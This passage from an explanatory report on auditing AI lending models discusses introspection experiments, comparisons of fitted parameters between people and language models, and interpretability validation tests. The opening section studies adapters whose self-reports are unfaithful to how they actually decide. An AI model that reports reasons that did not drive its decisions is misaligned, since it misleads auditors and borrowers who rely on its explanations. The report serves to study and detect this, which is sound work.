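The faithful adapters had an average similarity of 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. In the faithful group, importance peaked at layer 38 for both reports and decisions. In the unfaithful group, it peaked at layer 38 for reports and layer 49 for decisions. An auditor could calculate all this without understanding the report.

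Because gradients give only an approximation, the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They ranked each adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, turned on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect returned on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the claim that these adapters use the same weights for deciding and reporting.

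However, every faithful adapter used the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have caused part of the gap. The researchers' comparison within a single model avoids this problem. At the early checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter model reported the preferences of some of its 100 characters much better than those of others. Similarity was slightly higher for the characters it reported well, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The researchers call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

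### What the test would need on a deployed system

The experiments were designed to make the test easy. The true preferences were weighted sums of five numbers, which a regression can recover well, and the researchers knew them in advance. An auditor of a real lending model can't count on either advantage.

The adapters also put the new preferences in a small, known set of weights that the researchers could turn off. A bank that had trained an adapter on its own lending decisions could do the same. But if a model learned its lending policy along with everything else, an auditor would have to find the relevant weights before turning off that policy alone. Researchers have so far found such weights only for much simpler behaviour.

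The auditor would also need to know what counts as a high similarity score. The faithful adapters' scores varied so much that the unfaithful average of 0.08 was only one standard deviation below the faithful average. Atkinson and colleagues say their method separates groups, not individual models, and that a low score is only weak evidence against a report. An adapter with a low score might be giving accurate reports through an ungrounded process. To judge one bank's model, she would need similar models that she already knew to be faithful or unfaithful, and good reason to think their scores apply to the bank's model.

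*Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that whether a model's self-reports predict its behaviour depends on whether researchers ask for them in the same context as the behaviour. A faithful answer in an audit interview may therefore be weak evidence about the reasons the model gives while processing an application.

If the auditor can submit enough applications to estimate the weights, she can compare them directly with the model's report and doesn't need the internal test to check its accuracy. The test would be most useful for behaviour too rare to sample, or for claims about purely internal reasoning, but in those cases it is also hard to check whether the test works.

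### How well people report their own reasons

A loan officer's explanation may be no more reliable than a model's. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

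They argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it. The explanation is often right, but an outsider could have given the same one. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers' accounts of how these facts affected their rating of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, while the guesses of people who hadn't read the application correlated 0.98. The readers' accounts of how the facts affected how much they liked her correlated −0.31 with the real effects.

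Each of these correlations rests on only five facts, and critics have disputed the statistics. Nisbett and Wilson also admit they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their proposed standard is still useful. Under it, even an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Hoffman's judges, for example, may have been partly right about their weights because they remembered what they were trained to look for. A loan officer could likewise recite the bank's lending manual. Plunkett and colleagues' comparison with the original models is a control of this kind.

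Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people report the weights behind their choices more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for estimating those weights accurately.

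| Who reported | Correlation with fitted weights | Outsider's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.10 (original model) |
| GPT-4o-mini, before training on reports | 0.50 | −0.01 (original model) |
| People choosing homes | 0.80 | 0.63 (paid observers) |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | 0.32 (paid observers) |

The figures for people are averages of individual correlations, while those for models pool all the characters, so the two aren't directly comparable. People also had the advantage that they could remember the choices they had just made, and about half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the average for homes was 0.75, still above the average of 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted from a description of the task.

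People described how they combined the attributes less accurately. In each study, between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% by chance. Only 40% used a full weighted sum, and the others took shortcuts. Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies probably underestimated people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. An auditor who makes the same assumption about a language model could wrongly conclude that the model's report is unfaithful.

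It would be unfair for the bank to reject a model's explanations simply because they are imperfect if it accepts an officer's explanations without testing them. But the bank can test a model much more thoroughly. It can have the model decide the same application a thousand times with only the debt changed, and it can switch off parts of the model to check whether the explanation and the decision had the same cause, neither of which it can do with an officer.

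## Comparing fitted parameters with how people decide

A bank might say that its software decides on loans the way an experienced officer does. To test this claim, an analyst can fit the same decision model to the software's choices and to the officer's, then compare the parameters. But similar values mean little unless each parameter measures a distinct process in people. Psychologists checked this for a very common family of models and found that the parameters mostly did not measure distinct processes.

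### One person, three learning rates

Loan officers learn from results. One who keeps seeing restaurants default will probably become more reluctant to lend to restaurants. Reinforcement learning models describe this kind of learning with an expected value $Q$ for each option, which moves towards each new result $r$:

$$
Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})
$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At 0 the person ignores new results, and at 1 only the latest result counts. Many versions of the model have separate learning rates for good and bad results, plus a parameter for decision noise, the opposite of choice consistency.

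Researchers often treat a fitted learning rate as a fact about the person, like height. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session. They excluded some people who did too poorly, and the comparisons between tasks appear to cover 247 people. For each task, they compared many models and used the one that best reproduced people's choices.

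| Task | What people had to learn | Feedback | Mean learning rate from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Which of three buttons went with each of two to five items | Always accurate | 0.07 |
| Butterflies | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred | The right choice paid off 70% of the time, the wrong one 30% | 0.22 |
| Boxes | Which of two boxes held gold coins, with unannounced switches | The right box paid off 75% of the time, the wrong one never | 0.77 |

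If someone starts with an expectation of 0 and gets three rewards of 1 in a row, the average learning rates would raise the expectation to about 0.20 in the button task, 0.53 in the butterfly task and 0.99 in the box task. The parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The differences also suited the tasks, since the box task favours people who update quickly after a switch. The model for the button task also had a separate working memory component, which probably accounted for some of the fast learning.

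A learning rate could still describe a person if people with high values in one task also had high values in another. Eckstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. After they controlled for age, decision noise and learning rate from reward in the butterfly task each weakly predicted the same parameter in the other two tasks. Parameters from the box and button tasks didn't predict each other, and forgetting in one of the two tasks that measured it didn't predict forgetting in the other.

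The learning rate from bad results was the least consistent between tasks. In the box task it fell during childhood, reached its lowest point at about ages 13 to 15 and then rose. In the button task it rose steadily into early adulthood. Two researchers who each used only one of these tasks would have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about how teenagers learn from failure. The results probably differ because a bad result in the button task always means the choice was wrong, while in the box task the right box gives no reward a quarter of the time.

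Poor estimates could also make parameters look inconsistent, so the researchers simulated learners with the same parameters in all three tasks and ran the same analysis on them. Every parameter carried over across tasks in the simulation. Real people's values were significantly less consistent than the simulated learners' in most comparisons. The exceptions were the learning rate from reward between the butterfly and box tasks, and decision noise between the butterfly and button tasks.

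To test whether each parameter measured something distinct, the researchers also tried to predict it from all the parameters of another task. In the box task, decision noise, persistence and the learning rate from bad results all helped to predict the butterfly task's learning rate from reward, but the box task's learning rate from reward did not. Two working memory parameters from the button task also helped, so the butterfly task's "learning rate" probably measures memory as well as learning.

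The parameters were more consistent as descriptions of behaviour. In both the butterfly and box tasks, people who tended to repeat a rewarded choice had higher learning rates from reward. A fitted learning rate can therefore summarise what someone did in one task, but it can't show that they have a fixed process inside them. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

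An officer who handles both mortgages and card fraud might well have a very different learning rate for each, because mortgage defaults take years to appear while fraud patterns change every few weeks. Software that matched her on fraud could differ greatly from her on mortgages. At a minimum, an analyst has to compare the officer and the software on the same task with the same model.

### Centaur

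Another approach trains one large model to predict what people do in many experiments, instead of fitting a few named parameters. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained small adapters on a dataset called Psych-101. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the dataset covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments into text by hand, with each transcript recording one person's whole session. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

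Centaur predicted people's choices in data held back from training better than the specialised psychological models that Binz and colleagues compared it with. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story in the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, and each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly.

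Suppose a ship takes its rarer route and the player finds treasure on the planet it reaches. A player who repeats whatever worked will pick the same ship again, while a player who plans will switch to the other ship because it is more likely to reach that planet. Most people do some of each. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the standard psychological model of the task.

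Binz and colleagues reported two further results that might suggest a deeper similarity. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87% of the variation in how long people took to make it, compared with 75% for the original Llama. Its internal activations also predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did.

Orr and colleagues note that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published article uses the phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim with it. The article still describes a model that predicts human behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory of the mind.

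### Whether prediction explains anything

Orr and colleagues admire the dataset, but they think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition. Such a theory, as the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed it, combines mechanisms such as memory retrieval and skill learning, and uses the same set to explain many experiments. Centaur proposes no mechanism in psychological terms. Orr and colleagues describe it as a model of behaviour without cognition, which only predicts the next piece of text in all 160 experiments.

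They argue that any serious theory of memory rules out certain patterns, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones or finding a memory easier to recall as time passes. Centaur would probably learn these patterns just as readily as real ones if someone trained it on invented data that contained them. Its good predictions therefore don't show that it works like a human mind, because it could also have fitted the choices of creatures with quite different minds. They add that if its predictions had been poor, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up.

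This seems right about Centaur as a theory, but its predictions could certainly have failed. Llama without the extra training predicted choices in the magic-carpet version slightly worse than the psychological model did.

Some of their other objections are weaker. For example, they compare Centaur's 70 billion parameters with the 10 million choices in its dataset, which suggests that the model could have memorised the data. But training changed only the small adapters, not Llama's original parameters, and the tests used data that Centaur hadn't trained on.

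The critics make a stronger point about the use of text. The people in these experiments saw colours and pressed buttons under time pressure, while Centaur read a description of the colours and gave a response time as text. Nobody had tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version. If they don't, Centaur is predicting how people behave in a different task from the one it was given.

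The brain-scan result also has a fairly ordinary explanation. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each participant and brain region to predict brain activity from Centaur's activations. Orr and colleagues attribute the match to information about the task, which any system that follows the task must contain in some form.

### Other language models on the two-step task

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-level behaviour that a system works as people do. To show that such behaviour is weak evidence, they tried to match Centaur's result on the two-step task with five language models that had no training on Psych-101. They gave each model a file about the task's rewards, asked it for 300 decisions, and repeated each request 150 times to estimate how likely the model was to choose what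 a person had chosen.

They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. The table's last column shows each score as a typical probability.

| System | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the reward file | 0.54 | 58% |
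| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the reward file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the reward file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the reward file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards withheld | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, current rewards withheld | 0.69 | 50% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

Four of Da Pelo and colleagues' five models fit significantly worse than Centaur in an approximate test, although the researchers describe the fit as comparable. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, didn't differ significantly from Centaur, but this doesn't show that the two fit equally well. The researchers also had to estimate their models' probabilities by repeated sampling, while Centaur's came directly from the model, so they advise against treating the comparison as like for like.

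A bigger problem is that the reward file listed which aliens would give treasure on every trial, information the human players didn't have. When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested did barely better than chance. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model can predict human choices as well as Centaur, which had no such file.

The flaw helps their argument, though. A system that reads the answers before choosing is clearly not deciding as the players did, yet it outscored the standard psychological model. Anyone who treated the score as a measure of human-likeness would have ranked these systems above a model that psychologists designed to describe how people plan.

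They also argue that the response-time result adds little. People take longer over choices they are less sure about, so any system that accurately predicts choice probabilities will also partly predict response times. In another test, three of their language models made up brain activity for 14 regions, and the resulting patterns correlated between 0.86 and 0.93 with real scans. But the instructions included an example pattern, which the models may largely have copied. The test shows that a high correlation can be easy to get, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result was that easy to get.

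Da Pelo and colleagues then scored Centaur on a scale of cognitive plausibility. They listed four things a human-like system should do in the two-step task: update its values after each result, plan using the odds of each route, hold information between the two choices, and have a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with holding information between the choices. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but 0.17 for structure, and 0.42 overall. When they changed the weights by 30%, the overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

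The low structural score depends partly on untested judgements. Centaur's parameters certainly don't change during a session, and its memory is far larger than a person's. But the researchers gave it zero for planning because its design has no explicit table of the odds, without looking inside the network for one. Decompositions of small language models show that a network can learn steps nobody designed, so ruling out a mechanism requires evidence from the weights, just as establishing one does. The list of requirements also assumes that people solve the task as the standard theory describes, and Eckstein and colleagues' results give some reason to be cautious about that assumption.

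### People and language models on the same gambles

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fitted parameters directly. They gave three standard psychological tasks, with the same instructions, to 360 people (120 per task) and five language models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The people were mostly students in Xi'an, with an average age of about 19. All five models are now old.

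In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards. Two decks pay well at first but lose out in the long run because of large penalties. All five language models learned to avoid the bad decks better than people did. Li and colleagues fitted a model with four parameters to everyone's choices, and these are the average values for people and three of the language models:

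| | Learning rate | Choice consistency | Sensitivity to outcomes | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

An analyst who looked only at loss aversion might call GPT-4o human-like, because it was the one model that didn't differ significantly from people on that parameter. It differed clearly on the other three. Gemini's average consistency was almost exactly the same as people's, but people's values were spread about twelve times as widely. One person might be very consistent and another close to random, while Gemini was much the same in every session. (The fitting method pulls estimates towards the group average, which may account for some of this.)

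The name "learning rate" is also misleading here. In this model, the parameter $A$ multiplies the old value of a deck before the new result $u$ is added:

$$
E_{\text{new}} = A\,E_{\text{old}} + u
$$

A high value therefore means the player forgets slowly. After ten more rounds, a past payoff keeps about 3% of its influence on the average person and about 80% on DeepSeek-R1. In Eckstein and colleagues' models, a high learning rate means that new results quickly replace old ones, so someone who compared the two studies by the parameter's name would get its meaning backwards.

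In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet points on whether a red or a blue box hides a coin. People bet cautiously when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. The language models changed their bets far less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% of their points whatever the odds.

Li and colleagues also report that all five models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier than they are. This finding is much less convincing. The language models nearly always picked the more common colour, which is the best way to play and doesn't require a distorted view of the odds. The formula can't distinguish this strategy from distorted perception. The researchers also capped the distortion parameter at 5, and the estimates for GPT-4o and o4-mini were 4.98 and 4.99. Even at 4.99, the formula predicts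 that o4-mini would pick the more common colour only about 88% of the time at odds of 6 to 4. The estimates seem to reflect the cap more than how the models perceive probability.

In the last task, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. The average sensitivity to reward was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o. This gap of about 0.002 seems too small to matter, but it amounted to nearly 19 standard deviations because the values within each group varied so little.

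Li and colleagues conclude that language models act as if they relied on cognitive processes very different from people's. The flat bets, which don't depend on any fitted formula, are good evidence that the models behave differently from people, but the fitted parameters add less evidence than the statistics suggest.

### Checking parameters against age and IQ

If a parameter describes something real about a person, it should be related to facts about that person from outside the task. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used this to check psychological models generated by their system, DisCo. DisCo has a language model write candidate models as short programs, fits each one to people's choices, and uses the best as examples for the next round. It tried 200 candidates in each run.

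DisCo's models predicted choices better than standard ones in a planning task, a learning task and a memory task. Because a search that rewards only good predictions can favor programs that get them illegitimately, the researchers added a filter. It rejects any program whose predictions use the choice being predicted or anything that happened later, or that gives different answers to the same input. Da Pelo and colleagues' reward file breaks a similar rule, because it gave the models results that the players hadn't seen yet. Another component of DisCo removes redundant parameters.

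The planning task was another version of the two-step task, with data from 548 people. In three example runs with the filter, a parameter for how much people plan correlated with age (−0.19 to −0.23) and IQ (0.12 to 0.19), in line with earlier research. Without the filter, one run found the same pattern. Two others fitted the choices much better, but their parameters gave less consistent results. In one of them, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option was lower in people with higher IQs, whereas in every run with the filter it was higher. The better fit was probably misleading, since the unfiltered searches had produced programs that broke the rules.

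This is useful evidence that a good fit alone is a poor guide to what the parameters mean, but much weaker evidence that the surviving parameters isolate a process. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people, and Kwon and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate the contrast. A link with IQ could also reflect general ability or attention. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, people differed most in how well and how attentively they did the tasks, and several parameters varied with this.

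DisCo also shows how easily one explanation can replace another. The standard model of the learning task explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad results. DisCo's best model has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how quickly people forget the options they haven't chosen. The two accounts are distinguishable, at least in principle, because if DisCo's is right, people should be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone.

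An auditor can't apply the same check to a bank's software, because the software has no age and wasn't tested in the studies that link these parameters to IQ. Even if its planning parameter equalled that of an average 40-year-old, the evidence that the number means something in people wouldn't apply to the software.

### Whether accountability needs human-likeness

When a system and a group of people have similar parameters on the same task, under a formula that fits both well, their choices follow a similar pattern in that task. The parameters are a useful summary of those choices, but similar parameters don't show that the system and the people decide by the same steps, or that they would stay similar in another task, since people's own parameter values change so much between tasks. The prospect-theory fits have the same limits.

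The claim that software decides as people do is much easier to refute than to establish. If people bet less when the odds get worse and the software doesn't, the software isn't deciding as they do in that task, whatever its parameters are. But matching parameters can't show that the software decides as people do without evidence about the steps each takes to reach a decision.

None of the legal duties covered earlier requires showing that a model decides as people do, and that resemblance wouldn't justify a decision anyway. If a bank trained a system like Centaur on its officers' past decisions, the system might predict those decisions very well, including any that reflected prejudice against certain neighbourhoods. An applicant refused on that basis could fairly object that the officers' decisions were wrong too.

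The claim does matter if the bank makes it, for example by telling a court that its software exercises the judgement of an experienced underwriter. The bank should then have to prove or withdraw it. The claim also matters when someone uses a model in place of people, say to predict how borrowers will respond to a new repayment plan. Predicting behaviour may be enough for that, though, and Orr and colleagues suggest that Centaur's developers concentrate on such uses.

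Human reviewers may also need to know about differences. An officer who checks the software's decisions might assume that it becomes more cautious when a case is uncertain, as most people did in Li and colleagues' betting task. If it doesn't, she could approve the loans that most need a second look. The bank can check this by comparing the software's decisions on clear and borderline applications, and it can warn her without claiming to know how the software reaches those decisions.

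## Testing whether a link is valid

An auditor who relies on a link in a dispute should expect the other side to challenge it. She can prepare by running a series of tests, starting with the easiest, since a method that fails those isn't worth testing further. Each test rules out one way the link could be wrong, and a summary claim needs fewer tests than a mechanism claim or a human-likeness claim.

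### Recovering known parameters

Before fitting a model to a bank's software, the auditor can check that her method recovers parameter values she already knows. She picks the values, simulates decisions with them, fits the model to those decisions and compares the fitted values with the ones she picked. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) calls this parameter recovery. If the fitted values correlate weakly with the ones she picked, or tend to be too high or too low, her code has a bug or the decisions carry too little information to estimate the parameters.

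Take the invented debt-collection software from earlier. It either sold a debt at a sure loss of 10 or kept it and faced a 50% chance of losing 25. It also accepted or declined a gamble with equal chances of winning 20 and losing 10. Let $s$ be the natural logarithm of debts sold divided by debts kept, and $a$ the logarithm of gambles accepted divided by gambles declined. On average, $s$ is close to $2.5BL$ and $a$ is close to $B(10-5L)$, so the auditor can estimate loss aversion $L$ and consistency $B$ with

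$$
\hat L = \frac{4s}{a+2s}, \qquad \hat B = \frac{a+2s}{10}
$$

She simulates three versions of the software, first with 100 choices of each kind and then with 20. Suppose the simulations come out like this:

| True $L$ | True $B$ | Sold and accepted, out of 100 each | Recovered $L$ | Sold and accepted, out of 20 each | Recovered $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 70 and 90 | 0.87 | 17 and 16 | 1.43 |
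| 2 | 0.2 | 76 and 47 | 2.11 | 12 and 12 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 80 and 30 | 2.88 | 17 and 8 | 2.26 |

In the top row, 70 sales out of 100 give $s$ = 0.85 and 90 acceptances give $a$ = 2.20, so the recovered $L$ is 3.39 / 3.89 = 0.87. With 100 choices of each kind, all three estimates are close to the true values. With 20, the software that treats losses and gains alike looks more loss-averse than the software that counts losses double. An auditor with only 20 real choices of each kind shouldn't report a value for loss aversion, but she can usually have the software make more choices.

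According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a parameter can be identifiable but impossible to estimate precisely from a realistic amount of data. In the paper's simulations, doubling the number of choices of one kind cut the typical error in one parameter by about 27%. Adding the same number of choices of a different kind instead did not clearly reduce the error further.

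Recovery can also work for some values and fail for others. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), estimated learning rates tracked the true rates when the true rates were between 0.1 and 0.3 and the decisions weren't too noisy. Above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and mostly reflected the noise. The auditor should therefore simulate values in the range she finds in the real software.

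Adding parameters usually makes their true values harder to recover. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 for a model with one parameter to 0.44 for a model with nine. The model that fit the real data best had seven parameters and a correlation of only 0.63, so even the best-fitting model may have parameters that are too poorly recovered to interpret. Estimates can also be biased. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), refitting typically returned 0.25 for one measure of foresight when the true value was 0.43.

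Wilson and Collins warn that even a successful recovery is a best case, because the bank's real software probably doesn't work the way the fitted model does. The earlier test on simulated doctors was also a best case.

### Predicting held-out decisions

The auditor next fits her model to some of the real decisions and uses it to predict the rest. Wilson and Collins show why a good fit isn't enough by imagining a model with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person chose. This model fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others.

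A model fails this test if its accuracy falls sharply on new decisions or barely beats a trivial rule. If a bank approves 85% of applicants, a rule that always predicts approval is right 85% of the time, so 87% accuracy would be unimpressive. The auditor should also test the model on whole groups left out of the fitting, such as everyone who applied in one year, because applicants picked at random will closely resemble those used to fit it.

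Wilson and Collins write that fitted models are rarely informative when the effect they describe doesn't show up in simple statistics. If the model gives debt a large weight, the refusal rate should change when the auditor varies the debt on otherwise identical applications.

### Refitting with other samples, seeds and formulas

Fitting software searches for good parameter values by making small improvements, so it can get stuck at values that fit better than nearby ones but aren't the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend starting the search from many random points until the best score stops improving. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes 15 fits for each decision-maker, with five starting points for each of three divisions of the data.

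If fits from different starting points reach different scores, the search is failing, and more starting points may help. If they reach the same score with different parameters, the decisions don't determine the parameters, and the researcher needs different decisions or a simpler model.

She should also try other reasonable formulas, because the estimates can depend heavily on that choice, as they did with the two versions of prospect theory. If she is decomposing a network's weights, she can repeat the whole procedure from a different random start. If a factor changes sign or drops down the list of reasons between refits, she shouldn't present it to a court as a finding.

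### Looking for a rival explanation

Refitting compares an explanation only with slight variations of itself, so the auditor also needs to test different kinds of explanation. Wilson and Collins insist that these alternatives should have a real chance of being right.

A researcher can check in advance whether her data could distinguish between competing models by simulating decisions from each model, fitting all the models to each simulated dataset, and counting how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), the comparison often selected simpler versions of the fullest model, even on data that the fullest model had generated. Selecting a simpler version on real data would therefore have been weak evidence against the fullest model.

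Near-equal scorecards and the lender with reversed goals showed that many rival explanations can fit the same decisions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network leaves only one. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

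Researchers can use two strategies to explain a network. In "where-then-what", they first look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else. Then they work out what each neuron in the circuit does. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that might carry out its steps.

Researchers who start with an algorithm usually check it with interchange interventions. Suppose an auditor thinks one neuron in a lending network records whether an applicant has missed a payment. She runs the network on an applicant with a clean record and low debts, but replaces that neuron's value with its value from a run on someone who has missed payments. Her algorithm predicts that the network will now refuse the loan. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's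 output matches the algorithm's.

In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two, but found that both could be placed in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

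Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

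Some of these explanations barely differ. In one network from the paper's appendix, two algorithms use exactly the same neurons and differ only in whether each neuron's high value stands for a statement or its opposite. Two other interpretations differ only in how the output neuron would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs. It makes no difference to a refused applicant whether a neuron records "has missed a payment" or "has a clean record". But other explanations place the same step in different neurons, which matters to anyone who wants to remove that step. The researchers left out the larger circuits when they compared networks of different sizes, so those counts also miss some explanations.

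Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

- Researchers could accept several explanations, provided that each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.
- They could adopt stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, so the researchers suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out.
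- They could test each explanation against many criteria at once, as a proposed framework based on cognitive neuroscience recommends.
- They could conclude that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Physicists already live with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

They accept that large language models might not have this problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear as models get larger.

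### Intervening on the supposed cause

Well-chosen interventions can eliminate some rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, adapted here to lending. Two neurons, A and B, each switch on when an applicant has missed a payment, and the network refuses the applicant if either is on. Explanations that mention only A, only B, or both all predict every decision. A preference for simple explanations rules out the one that mentions both neurons but doesn't decide between the other two.

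Now the auditor switches A on for an applicant with a clean record, and the network rejects her application. The explanation with only B predicted an approval, so it is wrong. Switching B on rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation with both.

An explanation fails if the change it predicts doesn't happen, or if the output changes when it predicted no change. The auditor should write down the prediction before running the test, since it is easy to explain any result afterwards. In a large network, she won't know which interventions would distinguish between rival explanations, though adversarial ablation can search for damaging combinations of parts.

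Causal abstraction is a stricter version of this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on any step of the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates this with a small network whose weights were set by hand so that it has the same counterfactual behaviour as the algorithm.

Researchers match steps in the algorithm with patterns in the network using an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the axes, but the definition doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that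 no layer loses information about the input. With a flexible enough map, a match therefore doesn't distinguish the network from any other that performs the same task.

They also found such maps in practice. They tested language models with random weights, which couldn't identify who received something in a sentence with two names. With a complex map, these models matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of interventions. In the largest model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training.

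The complex maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that weren't in the training set. An auditor can use the same check by training her map on some kinds of applicant and testing it on others. She should also report how complex the map is, although Sutter and colleagues say nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

### Running the method on a random network

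In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance results. An auditor can run a similar test by applying her method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

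Many methods fail tests of validity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that researchers then try to label. In many settings, features from language models with random parameters scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models.

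*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. The auditor applies her method to the real network and to $N$ randomised copies, counts the number $k$ of copies that score at least as high as the real one, and calculates

$$
p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}
$$

If none of the 20 copies matches the real network, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two match it, $p$ rises to 3/21, or about 0.14, and she has little evidence that her method found anything the network learned.

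Researchers tested probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they didn't score significantly higher on any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than those on the random versions.

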